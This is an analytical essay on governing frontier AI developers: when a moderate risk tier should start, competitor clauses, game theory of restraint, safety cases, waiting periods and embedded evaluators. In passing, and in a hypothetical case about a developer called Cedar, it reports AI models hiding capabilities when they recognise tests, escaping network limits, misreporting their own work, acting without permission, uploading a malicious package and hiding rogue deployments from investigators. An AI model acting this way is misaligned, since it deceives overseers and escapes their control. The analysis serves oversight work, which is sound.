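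O'Shei would replace perplexity with tests of what agents do in isolated environments, such as whether they respect limits on their access. This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Altman and Brockman propose combining perplexity with other evaluations.

Perplexity seems better suited to deciding when to investigate than to deciding whether a tier applies. If a developer's new model had sharply lower perplexity than its previous one, with the same tokeniser and test text, an outside evaluator would have good reason to examine it, even if scores weren't comparable between developers. Mowshowitz likewise thinks the change within each model family matters most at first.

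### Whose finding should start the tier

Developers would make mistakes even with a common scale. Suppose five developers assess their own systems, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that its system has reached the moderate tier. If the errors are independent, a rule that starts the tier when any one developer reports reaching it would start it wrongly 22.6% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

Requiring two findings reduces this chance to 2.3%, because it excludes the cases with exactly one false alarm, which have a probability of 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.4%.

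Now suppose that all five are over the line and each has an 80% chance of detecting it. The "any one" rule fails only if all five miss it, so it works 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of the time. The "two or more" rule also fails if only one detects it, so it works 99.3% of the time. The second rule would seem to prevent nine in ten false starts with almost no loss in detection.

That comparison assumes that all five cross together. The same error rates give very different results if one or two developers are ahead of the rest:

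| Developers truly over the line | Chance that "any one" starts the tier | Chance that "two or more" starts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% (wrongly) | 2.3% (wrongly) |
| One | 83.7% | 15.1% |
| Two | 96.6% | 68.6% |
| All five | 99.97% | 99.3% |

When only one developer is over the threshold, the "two or more" rule fails about 85% of the time. It succeeds only if at least one other developer raises a false alarm. This case matters in practice because only Anthropic has declared its threshold for automated research met.

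The "any one" rule has the opposite weakness, which grows with each round of reports. If the five developers report three times a year and their errors are independent each time, the chance of at least one false start in a year is 1 − 0.774³, or about 54%. Under "two or more" it is just under 7%. Developers would probably not tolerate expensive precautions for long if they began by mistake about every other year.

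These calculations also assume that developers report what they find. Under the "any one" rule, a developer that was behind could declare a borderline finding to slow the leaders. Under the "two or more" rule, each developer could wait for another to go first. If reluctance halved each developer's chance of declaring a true crossing from 80% to 40%, the "any one" rule would still work 92% of the time when all five had crossed, but the "two or more" rule would work only 66% of the time.

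Shared errors weaken the figures further. In the extreme case, all five developers rely on the same test and always get the same answer. Five findings then give no more information than one, so both rules wrongly start the tier 5% of the time and detect a true crossing 80% of the time.

A much smaller overlap can still do serious damage. Suppose that in one case out of ten, all five developers' models recognise the tests and hide what they can do, so every developer misses the crossing. In the other nine cases, the developers' errors are independent, and each developer still detects 80% of crossings overall. Both rules then detect only about 90% of crossings. Under "any one", the chance that all five developers miss a crossing rises from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and adding more developers would hardly reduce it.

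Such overlap is likely, because Irregular has tested models for three developers and several developers may rely on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A common test would make developers easier to compare but also more likely to be wrong together. A tier could limit this by requiring a second assessment that uses a different method, preferably from a different evaluator.

An independent panel, rather than the developers, could decide when to start the tier. Independence alone wouldn't make it accurate. A panel with the same error rates as one developer would start the tier wrongly 5% of the time and detect a true crossing 80% of the time. But it would have no product to release, and it could see evidence from every developer.

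A panel would probably work best as a second step. The panel would have to investigate any developer's finding, and the tier would start only if the panel confirmed that someone had crossed the line. Suppose it confirmed 10% of false alarms and 95% of true crossings, independently of the developers' own errors. The chance of a false start would be 22.6% × 10%, or 2.3%, the same as under "two or more". If only one developer had crossed the line, the tier would start 83.7% × 95% = 79.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% under "two or more".

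The panel would need a deadline, because a leading developer could make a lot of progress during a long review. It would also need the power to open an investigation itself, in case every developer stayed silent. A sharp fall in loss could be one reason to open one.

Developers and governments have several ways to set up such a panel. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could help developers agree on definitions and a common test text. But the Forum would be a poor choice for deciding when the tier applies, because the decision would bind its own members.

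Amodei wants public agencies or government-licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as its staff. If other developers did the same, a panel could draw its evidence from people who had seen the internal models.

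METR's four-company pilot is the closest precedent. METR let companies withdraw silently, but a panel could not, because a company over the risk threshold could leave before the panel decided.

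## Why one developer may not keep costly precautions alone

Even if an independent panel found that a developer had reached the moderate tier, the developer might have a commercial reason to resist the tier's precautions, which take time and money. If rivals skip them, a careful company may lose customers, and the attack it was guarding against may still happen through a rival's model. Some developers' safety policies address this concern with a *competitor clause*, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival is going ahead without comparable ones.

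### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause is the plainest. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

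Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI may change it, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). As written, the clause applies only when a rival releases something, so a rival that kept a dangerous model in-house to speed up its own research would not trigger it.

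An appendix to Anthropic's current policy lists situations in which the company would improve its safeguards or hold back, and each situation depends on what the company knows about its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What the developer does | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation that the risk landscape has changed | May lower its requirements, and says so publicly | Requirements stay as they are |
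| Anthropic: it is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic: its competitors are safe | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their risk reduction, and delays if necessary | No commitment to delay |
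| Anthropic: a competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | No commitment to match it |

Developers rarely know much about their rivals' unreleased models or internal safeguards. When evidence about rivals is lacking, OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place, but Anthropic's appendix doesn't commit the company to delay. Each company judges that evidence itself.

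Anthropic's first two commitments probably do not bind it at present, although their capability condition may already be met. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic declared met in November 2026 based on models it expects to build. But the first commitment also requires clear evidence that Anthropic is far ahead, which it can hardly have if, as its chief executive says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to prevent it from applying. Even if Anthropic were 90% confident about each of four rivals, and the four judgements were independent, it would be only 66% confident about all four (0.9⁴).

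Other developers take their rivals into account when they measure risk. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. Meta, in a passage that METR quotes, bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's model would arguably no longer uniquely enable the scenario, and its rating could fall even though the model had not changed. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than an adjustment by OpenAI, which has promised to announce one.

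Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors only once its risk rating reaches "high", so at "moderate" it could cite competitors' conduct to justify going ahead without publishing the comparison.

### How Anthropic gave up its pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise more than this. PC Gamer quotes the company's original commitment, under which its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In March 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

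Version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but anyone who acts alone may lose. Catastrophic risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

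Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for everyone, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It also stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. Instead, it says a developer should make a strong argument that its systems are safe. Anthropic would like third parties to judge these arguments across the industry. Until they do, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision about Anthropic's own arguments.

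In the first of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for withdrawing the promise openly, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. In the second, he was much harsher about what replaced it. Outsiders had valued the old safety levels because they committed Anthropic to taking the measures even if they later proved expensive, or else admitting that it hadn't. He argued that a company judging its own safety argument can always find one convincing if it matters enough, and that the new policy had no gate that a model must pass before release.

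He also objected that Anthropic, by its own account, is not doing enough if it does less than it recommends for the whole industry, because it describes those recommendations as what it would take to keep risk low. He worried that without a firm commitment to pause, Anthropic would lose the practical ability to do so, or would not even consider it.

Later events have partly addressed the last worry. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it delayed the first stage of training for a new model. But because Anthropic is also free not to pause, this gives little assurance to a rival deciding whether to hold back.

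Anthropic's reason for the change also seems to justify a smaller change than the one it made. If the danger is that rivals will go ahead without safeguards, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and added an exception for when they do. OpenAI's clause has roughly that form. By Anthropic's own account, this had not yet happened, so the old promise could have stayed in force until it did.

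The best defence of Anthropic is that its old promise was already becoming hard to apply. The company had trouble telling whether its models had crossed a threshold, and a pause that depended on so close a judgement might have been costly and mistaken. This is a good argument for rewriting the thresholds, but a weaker one for removing the pause.

### Misuse and accidents add up differently

Anthropic's collective action argument is strongest for the kinds of risk where one developer's restraint does little to reduce the total risk.

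When five developers offer equivalent models, each model's marginal risk from misuse is close to zero, because an attacker who loses access to one can use another. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with help from any of the five models. If the developers withdrew their models one at a time, the attacker's chance would stay at 10% until the fifth was withdrawn, and then fall to 1%.

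One developer's restraint is somewhat more useful when the other developers' models have safeguards. Suppose there are five models, each with a filter that an attacker has an independent 20% chance of getting past. The attacker's chance of getting help from at least one model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67.2%. Withdrawing one model reduces it to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59.0%. That is a drop of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 20 if the withdrawn model had been the only one. But if one of the other four had no working filter, the attacker could always get help from it, and the withdrawal would make no difference.

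Accidents caused by misaligned models add up in another way, because each developer's model can cause one without any attacker choosing it. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic accident:

- With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90%.
- With four, it is 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.94%.

Each developer adds about 0.96 percentage points to the total risk, nearly all of its own 1%. A developer that removes its own risk therefore cuts the total by about a fifth, even if no other developer does the same.

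"Others do it too" is therefore a much stronger argument for weakening precautions against misuse than for weakening precautions against misalignment. OpenAI requires that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk. Weakening a misuse filter might well meet that condition if a rival's equally capable model has no filter, but weakening the controls on a misaligned model probably would not. If one developer's accident risk rose from 1% to 2%, the total would rise from 4.90% to 5.86%, and it would still rise if rivals were more careless.

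The accident figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that accidents are independent. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 1% chance that all five models share a hidden flaw and that any one of them would then cause the catastrophe. The total risk is 1%, and, as with misuse, it stays the same if one developer withdraws. Because the developers share methods, their models are likely to have some flaws in common, so one developer's withdrawal probably reduces the total risk by less than 0.96 percentage points. The reduction would be zero only if nothing about a developer's own training, access controls or monitoring affected the outcome.

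The second assumption is that one developer's restraint doesn't make the others more dangerous. Anthropic fears that it would. In the example, if one developer paused and each of the other four became a quarter riskier, at 1.25% instead of 1%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9875⁴ = 4.91%, about the same as if no one had paused. A long pause might have that effect if customers and researchers moved to companies with weaker protections, but a delay of a few weeks seems less likely to.

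### Two games

The arithmetic shows how restraint affects the world, but a developer also considers how restraint affects its own interests. Two simple models from game theory describe that decision. In each, two developers choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. Each pair of numbers shows how good the result is overall for the two developers, with the developer's own result first.

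| First game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Developer races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. Racing alone wins customers but exposes the racer to a disaster or a public backlash, so it is worth only 3. The danger for a developer that holds back is that the other races, which leaves it with 0.

The better choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or when *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Two developers who both want restraint can still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

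That confidence is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and just one of them racing is enough to spoil the result. The developer must then be more than 2/3 sure that all four will hold back. If the rivals choose independently and are equally likely to hold back, it must be more than 90% sure of each, since 0.9⁴ is just under 2/3.

The second game differs only in the value of racing alone, which is now 5, perhaps because a short lead brings in a large share of the market or speeds up the next round of research.

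| Second game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now better whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

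A penalty for racing can make mutual restraint stable. With a penalty of *f*, racing alone is worth 5 − *f* and racing together is worth 2 − *f*. If *f* is above 1, a developer does better by holding back when its rival does. If *f* is above 2, it does better by holding back even when its rival races. If *f* is between 1 and 2, the game is an assurance game, and holding back is better when *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 2 − *f*. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, each developer needs to think its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

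The developers can also penalize each other, without a government, if they face the same choice again and again. Each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races. A developer that races then gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Let *d* be the weight a developer gives to each round relative to the one before. Restraint holds if 4 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3.

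But the threat works only if the rival notices the racing. If the rival takes two rounds to notice instead of one, *d* must be at least 0.58 (the square root of 1/3). Unreleased models make such delays likely. The threat also fails if a developer expects to gain a lead so large that later rounds won't matter. The automated-research thresholds exist partly because that could happen.

### Which game developers seem to be playing

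The recent voluntary pauses don't fit the second game, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma with no penalty would never hold back alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI adds that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

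Anthropic then put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called this a substantial delay because the leading American companies are so close together.

OpenAI's pause doesn't fit the first game well either. In that game, a developer should hold back only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too, and OpenAI doesn't claim to be. More likely, holding back alone was worth much more than 0 to OpenAI. Its models had just broken out of their test environment and attacked another company, and a repeat could have harmed OpenAI more than losing a few weeks. If holding back alone is worth 2.5 in the first game, a developer does better by holding back whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 instead of 2 if the rival doesn't.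 Such a pause is good evidence that developers will act to protect themselves, but weaker evidence that they would accept losses mainly to benefit others.

Anthropic's delay is a little more informative, because Amodei said no particular incident had prompted it. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise does not support the idea that investors always punish restraint.

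The case for the second game depends on what happens over a longer period. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it expected rivals might go ahead without strong safeguards. Amodei now says that voluntary action by individual companies won't be enough and that the requirements must become mandatory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. OpenAI's leaders want common standards so that companies taking more precautions aren't at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies would benefit from rules that bind their rivals, and critics of Amodei's proposals ask whether regulation would entrench established developers. But these views come from people who have recently had to make the choice, and neither company claims it can hold back indefinitely while others go ahead.

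Lasting precautions also slow a developer down, and unlike a six-week delay, they do so every year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all its work, the same hardware would do 83% as much (1/1.2), a loss of about two months of computing a year. That is a large part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. The actual loss is probably smaller, because not all work needs the same monitoring.

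The evidence suggests that short pauses fit the first game, or a situation where restraint is even easier to sustain. For precautions that last for years, the second game is the safer assumption, especially for misuse, where a company that holds back alone bears the full burden and may protect almost nobody.

It is also worse to mistake a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game than the reverse. If developers rely on trust but are really in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint collapses, whereas adding a penalty in an assurance game just makes restraint easier. A penalty of 1.5 would lower the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 67% to 17% in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would still need 50% confidence, so the penalty would have to come with some way for each developer to check what the other was doing.

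## What developers would have to do at a moderate tier

Developers can hold one another to a precaution only if outsiders can tell whether each company is taking it. The table illustrates a possible moderate tier by combining six precautions that developers have proposed or tried. The combination is not any developer's own proposal.

| Precaution | Source | Main risk it reduces | Main cost | How an outsider could check it |
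|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights, even from the chief executive | Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Theft, and whatever the thief does next | Engineers' time, slower work on isolated computers | Try to steal dummy weights |
| Misuse safeguards good enough to support a strong argument for safety | Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Biological and chemical weapons | Blocked legitimate requests, no open weights | Pay testers to get past the filters |
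| A safety case before training continues and before internal use | OpenAI and Amodei | Misaligned conduct inside the company | Testing and writing for each model | Repeat the main tests |
| Training without internet access, with monitors that can stop it | OpenAI | Attacks on outside systems | Extra computing, fewer realistic tasks | Plant bad conduct and time the alarm |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor | Amodei | Progress too fast for people to oversee | Slower research | Compare computing records with the date training ended |
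| Embedded evaluators | Amodei | False or incomplete reports on the other five | Staff time, exposed trade secrets | Publish the terms of access and every refusal |

### What Anthropic asks of everyone

Mowshowitz thinks the most important promises in Anthropic's plans for itself are to publish Risk Reports, keep a public roadmap of its safety work, and let senior officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto big advances in capability. Anthropic can change the roadmap, and it describes the contents as public goals rather than commitments.

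Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to argue strongly that its models don't make small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm with known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic aims and expects to meet this standard even if other developers don't. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic doesn't expect to meet a recommendation alone unless it says so. If he is right, both Anthropic and its rivals would have to do more under a tier built on the recommendations.

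Readers can already see part of that gap, because each of the four risk chapters in Anthropic's February Risk Report ends by comparing the current situation with the industry-wide recommendations. A common tier could require the same comparison from every developer, which would take little extra work.

Anthropic's recommendation on model weights is more specific. It wants developers to reach about level 4 on RAND's security scale and to protect the weights from their own staff, including the chief executive. If the chief executive can order someone to bypass a security control, that control doesn't protect against the chief executive or anyone who has stolen their login. In practice, no one person should be able to copy the weights. Most of the other precautions depend on keeping the weights secure, because a thief can run the model without its filters and monitors.

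Anthropic's recent work gives some idea of the effort required. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and is replacing third-party software with its own. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but that figure is hard to interpret because most of the vulnerabilities could have been trivial, and a thief may need only one that remains. An outsider would learn more from whether a hired team could steal a set of dummy weights.

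Developers of open-weight models would find the tier hardest to accept. Mowshowitz thinks they presumably can't meet the recommendation on known weapons. The tier would effectively ban publishing the weights of a model that capable.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case requires a developer to show that going ahead is safe enough, whereas under most safety policies the developer carries on until it finds evidence of danger. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use it for decisions about both development and deployment.

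OpenAI applied the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration because new properties emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

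The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines recommend. Arranged as a safety case, the measures form a series of fallbacks:

1. Reviewers, both human and AI, clean up the training tasks so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating, and graders penalise attempts to hack the environment.
2. Automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning, so training is less likely to distort it. Developers also measure how often the model recognises tests, and set levels that block the run.
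3. Developers use versions of the model from partway through training to attack its own sandbox (the closed environment in which it works), and then repair the gaps.
4. A live monitor looks for misaligned actions, alerts someone on call and pauses the run automatically.
5. Storage that nobody can overwrite keeps a record of what the agents did.

OpenAI has good reason to plan for each step failing, because its agents got around their network restrictions in July and again in September.

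An evaluator could test several of these steps directly, for example by planting a known form of cheating in a training run and measuring how long it takes to trigger an alarm. Judging whether the whole argument is good enough is harder. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

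OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Amodei goes further in his November essay, proposing that companies complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that they disclose serious incidents (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A moderate tier would need to cover more than reinforcement learning, including internal use, because a model can do a lot of damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

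### Waiting before a model helps to build its successor

Amodei's proposed wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. He describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible. Under his proposal, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

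The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model lets a company do research at 1.8 times its unaided pace and the new one at 2 times. In 60 days with the old model, the company does 108 days' worth of unaided research instead of 120. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in 6 days. For a single model:

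delay = wait × (1 − old pace / new pace)

If the new model instead doubled the pace from 2 to 4, the same 60-day wait would delay the company's progress by 30 days. The rule therefore causes little delay after a small improvement and much more after a big jump, when overseers most need the time.

The delays add up over a series of models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. It estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by 37 days.

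A developer could avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into steps too small to count as significant. Ten gains of 3% compound to 34%. An evaluator should therefore compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. A common measure such as perplexity could help, despite its flaws.

The exception for safety work is another weak point, because safety research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

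### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

He is candid about why they are needed. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Longer reports would still leave that choice to Anthropic.

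Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the terms Amodei offered. Evaluators would have desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised to match the commitment.

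Both companies have since given evaluators some access, but Mowshowitz says neither has given them the full access of an employee. He blames the companies' need to protect intellectual property, which makes such access expensive and annoying even for a company that means well. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment illustrate the problem.

A tier could partly address this by requiring evaluators to publish a general description of each request the company refused. Readers still wouldn't see the secret material, but they would know what kinds of information the evaluators lacked. They could then distinguish a company that refused every request about its monitoring from one that protected only its training methods.

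### What OpenAI and Anthropic have already stopped

The pauses of 2026 give some evidence of how much restraint a company can tolerate. In late September, OpenAI paused training and inference (running trained models) for its most capable models. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

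On 18 November OpenAI described its frontier training in the present tense, so at least some training had probably resumed within about eight weeks. It said this training was taking place in systems it had restructured to cut whole clusters off from the internet. Better containment seems to have made the restart possible, more than any proof that the models were aligned. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

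At about the same time, OpenAI separately decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it lost a product and some months of work but not the most expensive part of the model. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have served users well. The decision is weaker evidence of restraint than the training pause, since a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell a model that misleads its customers.

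Anthropic has held models back for longer. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had also delayed one frontier model's full internal deployment and paused general release of new frontier models.

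Anthropic's best-known delay, of at least six weeks, applied only to pretraining its next model. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News reports that they will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. According to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and only Anthropic decides when its work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did delay something, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the registration statement for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could confirm both the original and delayed start dates in an afternoon.

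Companies can evidently stop a training run for weeks and hold back a release for months. But neither company stopped all its capabilities research, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone.

### A case: the model is already in use inside the company

Suppose a developer called Cedar finished training a model three weeks ago. It hasn't released the model, but its engineers use it every day to write code and prepare training data. An embedded evaluator then finds that agents running on it could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. That finding counts as "moderate" on the illustrative scale based on METR's four-company report.

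A rule that applied only at release would miss this case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, covers released models, but it covers internal models only when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The finding about Cedar's model would fit that description, but a finding that an employee could use the model to design a weapon might not.

On the first day, Cedar stops every tool-using agent running on the model. This can happen quickly. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its systems halt work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

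But stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Halting Claude Mythos 5 after it uploaded its malicious package to PyPI would have left the package online. So Cedar also cancels any passwords and access keys its agents could have copied and searches for agents still running elsewhere. If Cedar's monitors run on the same model, Cedar switches them to an older one, because a model that can hide from investigators may not report itself.

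Cedar retains the weights and all the records under the evaluator's control. Anthropic couldn't have re-run the PyPI incident if it had responded by deleting everything.

Cedar also notifies the independent panel, which tells other developers what kind of test the model failed. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. On that principle, Cedar's rivals would run the same test on their best internal models and apply the tier's precautions while waiting for the results.

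In the first month, Cedar has to find out how the model could hide and what it did during its three weeks of use. If agents made 2,000 code changes a week, there are 6,000 to review. At 20 minutes each, that would take 2,000 hours, or two full weeks for 25 engineers. They would start with changes to monitoring, access controls and training data, where a planted weakness could outlast the model.

Cedar would keep serving customers with its older models and studying the new one in a sandbox, but it would not use the new model for capability research. The 60-day wait should start when the evaluator reports its finding. If it started at the end of training, Cedar would have only 39 days left to wait, and a developer that had used its model for two months before anyone noticed the problem would have almost none.

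By the end of the month, the panel confirms or rejects the finding, and Cedar publishes an account of it. Anthropic already has a comparable deadline. Mowshowitz reports that it must revise its last Risk Report within 30 days of realising that an internal model requires an update.

Cedar shouldn't have to wait for the model to become less capable, since that won't happen. It leaves the tier when the remaining danger has fallen, which the panel could judge by four conditions:

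- Cedar and the evaluators can explain how the model was able to hide.
- A new safeguard detects this in tests designed by people who didn't build the safeguard.
- Cedar has reviewed the model's earlier work and repaired any damage.
- The panel accepts a safety case that includes these results.

If the model still got past the new safeguard in 1% of attempts, the safeguard would catch every attempt in 300 independent trials only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Catching all 300 is therefore good evidence that the model gets past less than 1% of the time, provided it can't tell it is in a trial. The evaluators would need to test that assumption separately.

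If Cedar can't meet the conditions, it can retire the model and train a new version from the same base, much as OpenAI plans to do after GPT-6.1 Astra. Each of its rivals would leave the tier once it satisfied the panel about its own models. If they all had to wait for Cedar, a developer that had fallen behind could delay the leaders by taking its time.

### Too weak, too costly or too permanent

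Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that measures like these are far too weak. He supports the wait, but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By his estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

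Amodei's goal was much larger. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait gains 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait gains 2.1. If the gain per day keeps falling as waits get longer, gaining a full year would require waiting more than 174 days (365/2.1), or about six months. Their estimates and Lifland's come from the same forecasting model, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

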